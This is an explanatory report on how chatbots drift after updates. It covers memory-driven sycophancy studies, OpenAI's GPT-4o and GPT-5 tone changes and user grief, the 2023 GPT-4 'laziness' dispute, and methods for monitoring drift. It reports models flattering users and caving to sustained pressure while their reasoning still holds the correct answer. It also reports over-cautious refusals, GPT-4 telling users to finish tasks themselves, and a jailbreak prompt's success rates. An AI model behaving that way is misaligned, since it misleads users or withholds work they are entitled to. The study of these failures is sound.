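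Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used the most realistic data. Over two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

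Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a short profile that a model had written from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full chat history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
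| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from, possibly because the profile was accompanied by an instruction to personalise the answer. If so, part of the effect comes from the system prompt, and a company might be able to reduce it by rewording the instruction.

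Three models also became 5 to 15 points more sycophantic when the researchers gave them long, unrelated conversations with no personal details, so information about the user did not cause all of the increase.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this more directly, with invented users and questions designed to invite agreement. Giving the models a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. The same profile had almost no effect when it described someone other than the user, and long text about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, which suggests that the models were responding to the user's personal details. The effect of the profile shrank to about 2 to 4 points when a long conversation separated it from the question. The effect also varied greatly between models, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

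#### What a memory leaves out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a reason why a summary can do more harm than a full record. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked five models a related question, giving them either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They measured how often a model that had originally been right switched to the answer the user's mistake implied.

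With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from the three memory systems, it switched on 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. Mem0, the system with the 41.2% rate, added an average of only 47 tokens. GPT-5.2 switched much less often on scientific and medical questions, at 1.1% with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with memory.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that extracts the notes. A conversation includes the chatbot's objections as well as the user's claims, but the notes may keep only what the user believes. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was similar whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%.

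On moral questions that a model had at first got wrong, memory notes of the user's correct belief led it to the right answer 72 to 87% of the time. So the notes made models follow the user more closely, whether or not the user was right.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rate. It gave 18 models a list of memories and a question that called for an objective answer, and the median model failed on 97% of the sycophancy cases. But it used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably caused failures. The figure therefore shows how easily memory can bias a model, but is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

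#### Evidence that personalisation can do less harm

Kelley and Riedl (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They asked nine models questions with and without a randomly generated user description, and another model compared the two replies. If the description made no difference, that model should choose each reply half the time.

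When people asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, but it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. Models often used information about the user to suggest a different way of looking at things. The result was less reassuring in debates, where the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs.

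Like Jain and colleagues, Kelley and Riedl used Reddit disputes in which the poster was at fault, but they found that personalisation did not affect how models assigned blame. The results may differ because Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the description of the user, whereas Jain and colleagues told them to personalise their answers. Kelley and Riedl's descriptions were also random lists of traits rather than profiles of real users.

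More agreeable replies don't necessarily have a large effect on people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions with some people, had a survey-based profile of others, and had no personal information about the rest. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, but personalisation did not increase this effect or make them accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

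Both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, but it already had instructions to personalise its replies, and the researchers suspect that these instructions explain the difference. The study did not measure how often the chatbots agreed with people, so it can't show whether memory made them more sycophantic.

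### How these changes compare with retraining

| What changes | How quickly it takes effect | How the company reverses it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Almost immediately | Restores the old text | The wording, if the company publishes all of it |
| Serving software or default settings | When the company deploys the change, sometimes for only some users | Restores the old code or setting | Usually only the symptoms, because the model's name stays the same |
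| Memory | Gradually for each user, or at once if the company switches on a new feature | Turns the feature off, or changes what it stores and how the model uses it | Users may be able to read their own stored memories, but not other people's |
| Weights | After a new round of training | Restores an old checkpoint, or trains the model again | Often a new version name or release note |

Reversing a change is usually much quicker than discovering that it needs to be reversed. Anthropic removed its word limits after four days, which only required deleting a line. OpenAI had to replace a model, but it also started withdrawing its April 2025 update after about four days. The routing error lasted a month because Anthropic did not know about it.

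Retraining is harder to undo than a prompt change when the company wants to keep the rest of the update. A company can delete a bad line from a prompt and keep everything else. OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o within about a day, but only by giving up any improvements in the new version. Habits in the weights can also pass to later models through training data, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins apparently did. Removing a bad prompt normally ends its effects, though old output can return through the web, as it did when Grok searched for its surname.

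Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cause by comparing the same model across products and platforms. In spring 2026, Claude Code was getting worse while Anthropic's API still worked normally, which pointed to the software around the model. The same comparison would have been less useful in 2025, when the faults also affected the API, but comparing the API with Amazon's platform could have helped.

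Drift caused by memory is the hardest for outsiders to detect. A researcher who tests a chatbot from a new account has no stored history, so the chatbot can behave normally in the test while flattering people who have used it for months.

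## Corrections that overshoot and users who want the old behaviour back

A company that knows why its chatbot has drifted still has to decide how the chatbot should behave. Rolling back to an earlier version may leave a milder form of the same fault, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Any other fix means choosing a new level of warmth, caution or praise, and users disagree about which level is right.

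### ChatGPT stops using names

In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI told the model to use names less often, and GPT-6.2 followed in late November. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that one user then had six conversations in which ChatGPT never used their name, although it had access to it, and that another got generic pet names even though their preferred nickname was in ChatGPT's memory. In December, OpenAI's Justin Bleuel announced a fix and wrote that "we, admittedly, overcorrected!"

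Bleuel said OpenAI had given the instruction to "the previous model". It may have worked reasonably well for that model but been too strong for GPT-6.2. OpenAI has not explained how the instruction carried over, or whether it was part of the system prompt or of training. "Less often" also doesn't specify how much less.

Training can overshoot in a similar way, because a penalty on one behaviour also reduces any good behaviour that the developer's detector confuses with it. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward of every reply that a detector marks as too validating. At an optimisation pressure (*β*) of 5, and with rewards otherwise equal, the odds of such a reply fall to about 8% of their previous value. A model that praised a hopeless business plan 60% of the time now does so 11% of the time, as the developer wanted. But if the detector also marks gentle replies to people whose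 mother has just died, the share of gentle replies to them falls from 80% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but detectors can make this mistake because flattery and comfort use many of the same phrases.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a much bigger dispute with its users in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. Many users called GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend.

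OpenAI had also cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o with petitions and personal testimonies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI relented the same month and gave paying subscribers back GPT-4o and several other old models, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*. The company later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

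Altman also promised to make GPT-5 warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", as quoted in Beebom's *OpenAI to Improve ChatGPT 5’s Personality After User Backlash*. By adding "to most users", he conceded that some people had never found GPT-4o annoying.

GPT-5's tone was arguably an overcorrection, since OpenAI soon began changing it. The company never disowned the reduction in flattery or the firmer response to delusions, and outside experts judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. But users got the colder tone and the safer answers in the same release, so those who complained about coldness could have been objecting to either one.

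### Code Orange

In October 2025, OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT both safer and more appealing. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better and calm conversations down. By mid-month, Altman was saying the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions.

The memo with the target of increasing daily users by 5% came that same month. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, linked to it in a message that declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message. On 27 October, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

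Altman had promised a warmer GPT-5 two months before the memo, so we can't conclude that the memo caused the warmer models that followed. The memo is better evidence of the pressure on OpenAI as it decided how warm to make them. More warmth would probably help OpenAI meet a target for daily users, while discouraging reliance might make the target harder to meet.

### Changes of tone from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

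OpenAI described most of the later changes in its release notes:

| Date | Change | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 replaces GPT-5 | More conversational |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Keeps GPT-5.1's warmer tone |
| 22 January 2026 | New system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February 2026 | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | "More measured and grounded in tone" |
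| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer overlong replies |

A January update made ChatGPT's quick-reply model "more conversational", and a February update 19 days later made it "more measured". The second may have been a correction of the first, but OpenAI's notes don't describe it that way, and a chatbot can be both conversational and measured if it judges the occasion well. OpenAI published no measure of warmth with either update, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was getting closer to a good setting or swinging back and forth.

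Caution may have overshot as well. In January 2026, the company said it was working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It justified the removal by saying that users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. GPT-4o stayed available through the API.

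The 0.1% figure makes demand look smaller than it was. Only paying customers could get GPT-4o back, and they had to look for it among the older models, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. Even 0.1% could be about 800,000 people, if OpenAI was counting from the 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025.

Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model colder, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. A month later it also retired GPT-5.1, the first of the warmer replacements, which had been out for four months.

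### Grief after an update

The best-studied case of users mourning a chatbot's old personality involves Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before began answering "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

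The change to Replika was deliberate, unlike ChatGPT's drift into flattery, but it is still useful evidence of how a sudden change of personality affects people. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) draws on 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

- Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60.
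- The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from 4 posts to 63.
- Posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321.

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in early 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 of the 100 described losing the companion altogether.

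These posts are not diagnoses, and upset users are more likely to post. The researchers also surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, most of whom paid for the app. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only close family members ranked higher.

#### Letting users go back

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Participants imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half also read that they could return to the old version. They rated how much they would mourn the original companion on a scale that went up to 100.

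| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the old version helped, but people who had it still reported far more mourning than those whose companion had not changed. When the companion had not changed, offering the option made people feel slightly worse, perhaps because they then suspected a hidden difference.

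Even improvements could upset people. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning scores averaged 13.9 when nothing changed, 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40.0 when its new abilities let it love more than 600 other users at once. In both experiments, people mourned more when they felt the companion was no longer the same one.

Participants only imagined these updates, which is a serious limitation. But the review article *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes the same pattern in a survey of real Replika users soon after the 2023 change. Those who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health.

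#### From Replika to ChatGPT

In a study published in 2026, De Freitas and other researchers compared the Replika change with the launch of GPT-5. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some ChatGPT users also wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum used terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

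Even a general-purpose assistant produced a reaction of this kind. The rise may have been smaller for ChatGPT because its purpose is less intimate, but it may also have been smaller because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users had no warning. Some of the negative ChatGPT posts were probably ordinary product complaints, for instance from people who had lost access to other models they used for work.

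Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o movement. The Decoder reports that Lai found people grieving for GPT-4o much as they would for a friend who had died. The posts illustrate this grief, but we can't tell from them how common it is because they all came from a protest campaign.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched four databases and found 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. They rated 13 of the 14 as high quality but call their conclusions preliminary. Users' reactions resemble those after a breakup. The evidence does not establish that dependence on a companion is a clinical disorder. Some users cope by exporting their chat history and writing prompts to recreate the lost personality on another service.

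Companies could make these endings easier for users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how a relationship with a chatbot should end. According to a forum summary, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, the paper recommends advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", readable copies of old chats and a review of the psychological impact before any major update.

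Advance notice alone may do little to prevent protests. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice, and they protested. Users of GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, had about four weeks' notice before its retirement on 23 December, and they protested too. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) describes users on X angry at losing their favourite model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) quotes the reaction "this is painful" and reports that fans consider GPT-6.2 inferior. Neither article measures how widespread the anger was, and users who think a new model is worse at its job are not necessarily grieving the old one.

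### Whether to give users what they ask for

OpenAI says it wants to treat "adults like adults". On this view, people who know that GPT-4o is a program and still prefer its company are entitled to that preference, just as others are entitled to spend their evenings on video games, and a company that overrules them is deciding what is good for people it has never met.

OpenAI's staff had this argument before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika was using one of the company's language models, and some employees worried about users who had fallen in love with their chatbot companions. Others replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its technology for adult content. In October 2025 it said it would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI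 policy researcher who had opposed working with Replika, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

The argument against restoring the old behaviour just because users ask for it is that the drift may have helped create the demand. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, which made it more validating, and people grew attached to it over months of conversation. If the company treats that attachment as proof that users were better off with the old behaviour, it repeats its earlier mistake of treating a thumbs-up as proof that a response was good for the user.

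The evidence suggests this is partly right. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a flattering chatbot more and had trouble recognising the flattery, so their preference for it was not well informed. De Freitas suspects that strong reactions to updates come from both the apps' design and their users' circumstances, such as having few offline friends. But the drift of spring 2025 can't be the whole explanation. People also mourned Replika, and they protested over GPT-5.6, which came out almost a year after OpenAI cut back on validation. A better test would randomly give new users a warm or a cool chatbot for some months, then let everyone choose between the two.

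People also disagree about how many users are at risk. Altman wrote of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the danger, because the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who could be 5 to 15% of the population. The two statements don't directly contradict each other, since being prone to delusions is much more common than having a crisis. But if the higher figure is the relevant one, a more validating chatbot puts tens of millions of ChatGPT's users at risk.

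De Freitas, whose research documents the grief, does not think that attachment to an AI is "problematic per se", because it can make people feel secure and supported. The danger is that a company's decisions can then hurt them. This seems the most useful view. Someone who is already attached will suffer from an abrupt change, whatever caused the attachment. That is a good reason to make changes slowly, but not to train the next model to produce the same attachment in new users.

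### Selectable personalities

If users want different things, a company can let each of them choose. Before GPT-5.1, ChatGPT had a few optional personalities, including "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd", according to Axios. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI expanded the list to eight: Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy. In December 2025 it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists.

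Such controls are a sensible way to handle differences in taste. Someone who wants a brisk answer about a spreadsheet and someone who wants a friendly chat no longer have to get the same tone. A mistake like the one over names also does less harm, at least when there is a control for that habit.

Letting users adjust a chatbot's warmth works less well for sycophancy, because they can see how warm a reply is but often can't tell whether it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warmer made more factual errors, especially when a user was sad or mistaken. A warmth control that works through instructions may not have the same effect, but if it does, users who turn it up get less accurate replies without being told. The users most likely to choose constant reassurance may also be the ones it harms most.

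Personalities don't relieve the company of choosing a default either. Many people never open the settings, and anyone who does is adjusting a tone that OpenAI has already set. Every option also adds to the work of testing. If each of the four controls has three positions (less, default and more), then with eight personalities there are

$$8 \times 3^4 = 648$$

combinations, any of which might behave badly in a way that the others don't. The effects of an option can also reach people who never chose it, as apparently happened when the reward for the Nerdy style spread goblins through ChatGPT.

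A personality setting also can't preserve the chatbot that somebody is used to. "Friendly" describes a style, and each new model will carry it out differently. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its users had Friendly and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, but many of them still wanted GPT-4o. The company can also remove a setting. When it dropped Nerdy, it said it wanted to simplify the options and improve response quality, and it moved everyone who had chosen that style to the default.

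## Measuring drift and catching it before release

Users have often complained about drift before anyone measured it. Measurement can show whether a chatbot really changed, but the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts, as it did in the first well-known attempt.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered dated copies of both through its API, so the researchers could send the same prompts to each version.

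| Task | Score | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions about prime numbers | Correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| 50 easy programming problems | Replies that ran as code and passed the tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

On a fourth task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 points.

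Each prime-number question included a number, such as 17077, and an instruction to think step by step about whether it was prime. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, and its replies averaged 821 characters. In June, its replies averaged 4 characters, and nearly all were just "No".

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores 0%, even if neither can recognise a prime. They also tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 labelled almost every number prime, while the June version labelled almost every number composite. Even when the March version showed its working, it typically listed the possible divisors and ruled them all out without doing the divisions.

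Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but not a loss of capability. A model's *capability* is what it can do with a suitable prompt, while its *behaviour* is what it does with a particular one. Capabilities come mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability.

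Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. With equal numbers of each kind,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{prime}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{composite}}$$

where each *a* is the model's accuracy on that kind of number. GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If its scores on primes were still 97.6% and 2.4%, it got about 70% of the composites right in March and nearly all of them in June. The June version was therefore answering "composite" almost regardless of the number, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said, but the March version seems to have done better than guessing. Their composites may have been harder, because they left out any number with a factor below 30.

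The programming result had a simpler explanation. In June, GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code, which stop the reply from running if a program uses it unedited, even when the code itself is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code was correct. But they agreed that a change like this can break software built on the model, and that knowing the model still has an ability is little comfort to users whose old prompts no longer bring it out.

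OpenAI probably intended some of the changes, such as making GPT-4 harder to trick. A popular prompt for getting around its safeguards produced direct answers to 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. The shorter answers about primes look more like an accident. Some users complained about the June version, and OpenAI kept the March one available until at least summer 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*.

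### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In November and December 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave simplified answers, left code unfinished or told people to do the work themselves. CIO Dive quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who said that informal testing suggested the complaints might be true. Mollick said GPT-4 could still do the tasks but prompted users to do them instead.

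OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". Users could still have been right about the change, because the version from 11 November could already have been lazier than the one before it. The statement also covered only the model, so the system prompt or the serving software could have changed since. OpenAI acknowledged that an update might worsen responses to only some kinds of prompt, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice.

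One popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people work less in December. ChatGPT's system prompt contained the date, so the model's behaviour could in principle change with the calendar. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving the model a single programming task through the API, telling it in some runs that it was May and in others December. Willison quoted Lynch's results, in which replies averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December (477 replies for each month, *p* < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

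With a *p*-value that small, luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference on that prompt. But 477 replies to one prompt are not evidence about other prompts, and a 5% difference in length is much milder than refusing to finish a task. Some people had trouble reproducing the result. Zaharia, a researcher on the March and June comparison, told CIO Dive that the effect was small and could be due to chance.

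Users can also become harder to please. When people complained about GPT-4 earlier that year, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, suggested that heavy users may come to see a decline that isn't there, according to Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy*. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar theory, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more.

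In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). So the company accepted that the model sometimes failed to finish tasks. That supports the users' description of the behaviour, but not their belief that it had recently got worse. Testing that belief would have required running the same prompts on versions from before and after the complaints began.

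### Whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at trends across many models and seem to disagree about flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models and found no trend over time in how much they sided with the user. They sent each model 60 opening messages about 30 decisions, with one message leaning each way on every decision. A model's score was the share of arguments in its replies that supported the user's leaning. Because the messages come in opposite pairs, a model that argued for the same choice whichever way the user leaned would score 50%, however one-sided its arguments were. Every model scored above 50%. Since 2024 the average score has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year (*p* = 0.766). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.3 points a year, so a large rise on this measure is unlikely.

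The other study is Queen and Zou (2026), *The shelf life of LLM findings*. Queen and Zou, both at Stanford, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend and calculated

$$e = \frac{\text{effect in September 2026, according to the trend}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

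They called a finding expired if *e* was 0.2 or less. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, including six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. For example, newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them. But three findings had grown stronger, including the finding that models give more praise to things the user says they like.

Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reported the study in the Russian magazine TechInsider under the headline "AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more" (translated from Russian). The headline accurately describes one finding but is misleading about the study as a whole, because more than half of the findings on sycophancy and deception had nearly disappeared.

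The remaining conflict is between the growth in preference-following praise and Conlon and Schwardmann's flat trend. They also rated how flattering each reply was and found no trend there either. At least four differences could explain the conflict.

A rating of flattery measures how much praise a reply contains, whereas Queen and Zou's strengthened finding concerns how much the praise changes with the user's opinion. Suppose an old model gives every poem 8 out of 10, while a new one gives 8 to poems the user likes and 4 to poems the user dislikes. If the user likes half the poems, the average rating falls from 8 to 6, but the effect of the user's opinion grows from 0 to 4.

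Conlon and Schwardmann used prompts about decisions such as how much to save or how much of a sum to give away. Chatbots may give a different kind of flattery to people who ask for feedback on their own work.

A few unusual models affect a trend fitted to 20 models more than one fitted to 102. Queen and Zou say that an expired effect can still be strong in individual models. Similarly, an effect that has grown overall may still be weak in some models.

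**Scoring.** The ratio *e* compares each effect with its original size, so an effect that falls from 60 points to 10 has expired, even though it is still larger than one that has doubled from 2 points to 4. Conlon and Schwardmann's method could also hide small changes, because they counted replies with no arguments on either side, 26.9% of cases, as an even split. Anthropic retired their original scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4, from its API, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the models they added after April 2026.

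Neither study supports a general claim that chatbots are becoming more sycophantic, but an individual release can still be unsafe when the overall trend is flat. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was public for less than a week and would barely affect a trend line fitted through three years of models.

#### Longer conversations

The encouraging results on challenged answers may also depend on how long the challenge lasts. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, used a language model to play a user who is wrong and keeps arguing, adapting its arguments to the replies for up to 25 turns. The test covered four commercial systems and three versions of a small OLMo 3 model, with 100 questions based on false assumptions and 100 unethical requests.

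Every model gave way more often as the conversations got longer. Some increase is to be expected if a single concession counts as failure. With a constant chance *h* of giving way on each turn, the chance of having given way by turn *k* is

$$1 - (1-h)^k$$

If a model has a 3% chance of failing on each turn, it will fail in about 6% of two-turn tests and 53% of 25-turn tests. A short test can therefore make a model look robust when a persistent user would probably get it to fail.

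The adaptive user also got models to give way more often than a pre-written script did, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with success. Where Huang could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded, which is evidence that ignorance did not cause those failures.

### How outsiders look for silent changes

Outsiders without access to a company's weights or code can send its chatbot the same prompts every day and watch for sudden changes in the answers. Vasilyev found three poorly announced changes this way. James Zou, who worked on both Stanford studies, told CIO Dive that companies using language models need to monitor them continuously.

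Anyone monitoring a chatbot for drift first has to measure how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues calculated *overlap*, the share of prompts on which two versions give the same final answer. An overlap of 90% suggests very little change if the old version, run twice, gives the same answer on only 91% of prompts, but it is good evidence of a change if that figure is 99%.

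For a behaviour that each reply either shows or doesn't, a standard test is

$$z = \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂ are the rates before and after, *p̂* is the rate across all replies, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of replies. If a chatbot agrees with false claims in 10% of 1,000 replies one week and 13% of 1,000 the next, *z* is about 2.1. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time.

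A monitor that tests every behaviour at the 5% threshold will accumulate false alarms. Tracking 20 behaviours every day for 30 days means running 600 tests, and about 30 of them will pass the threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests solves this, but *z* must then reach about 3.9, so the monitor will miss many small changes. It is better to treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate, then test the suspected change on new prompts.

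Several other things can cause false alarms:

- **Too few prompts.** Lynch's experiment had plenty of replies, but they all answered the same question. The formula above treats replies as independent, so repeating one prompt makes the result look more general than it is.
- **A change of format.** GPT-4's formatting marks made correct code count as a failure.
- **A change in the scorer.** If a language model marks the replies and its developer updates it, the chatbot may appear to drift when only the marking has changed. The remedy is to keep the old replies and have the new scorer mark them again.

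A monitor can also miss real drift. Companies run A/B tests, so an outsider's account may be in the group that still has the old version. API tests don't include the chatbot's system prompt, and a new account lacks the kind of memory profile that made some models much more sycophantic in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

### Tests before release

Developers have better access than outsiders, since they can run the old and new versions side by side before release. OpenAI said in December 2023 that it tested new models with offline evaluations and A/B tests and then tried to make a "data driven decision". It still relied mainly on those two checks in April 2025, when both gave favourable results for the update that flattered users.

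After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In the simplest kind, the developer uses a fixed set of prompts that contain false claims, bad plans or weak work, and counts how often each version endorses them. A modest increase takes many prompts to detect reliably. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 690 independent replies from each version.

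The developer also has to decide what result would block a launch. If the only rule is that a new version may not be more than 2 points worse than the last, five updates can make the model 10 points worse without breaking the rule. A fixed limit on how badly any version may score prevents this build-up. Comparing the April 2025 update of GPT-4o with the March version, which was already sycophantic, would have measured only the added flattery.

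Prompts written for a test may not resemble what people really ask, so a developer can replay real conversations if users have agreed to this. The developer cuts each conversation off just before one of the chatbot's replies, has the old and new models each write the next message, and compares the two messages without knowing which model wrote which. But the earlier replies came from the old model, so a replay can't show how a user would have responded to the new model or where the conversation would then have gone.

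Automated audits can follow a conversation further because a second model plays the user and reacts to what the chatbot writes, as in Huang's benchmark. The results depend on how realistic the simulated user is and what the audit looks for. A developer can also use persona vectors to compare the two versions' internal activity, but only for traits it has thought to check.

The remaining checks involve people. In an opt-in trial, volunteers use the new version and describe what they think of it, which gives the developer more information than a thumbs-up. In a staged release, the company gives the update to a small share of users and waits before releasing it to more. OpenAI took only two days to release the April update to everyone. If it had stopped at 1% for a week, about 5 million of its 500 million weekly users would have had the new version, probably enough to produce the same embarrassing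 screenshots.

| Check | What it could have caught in April 2025 | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
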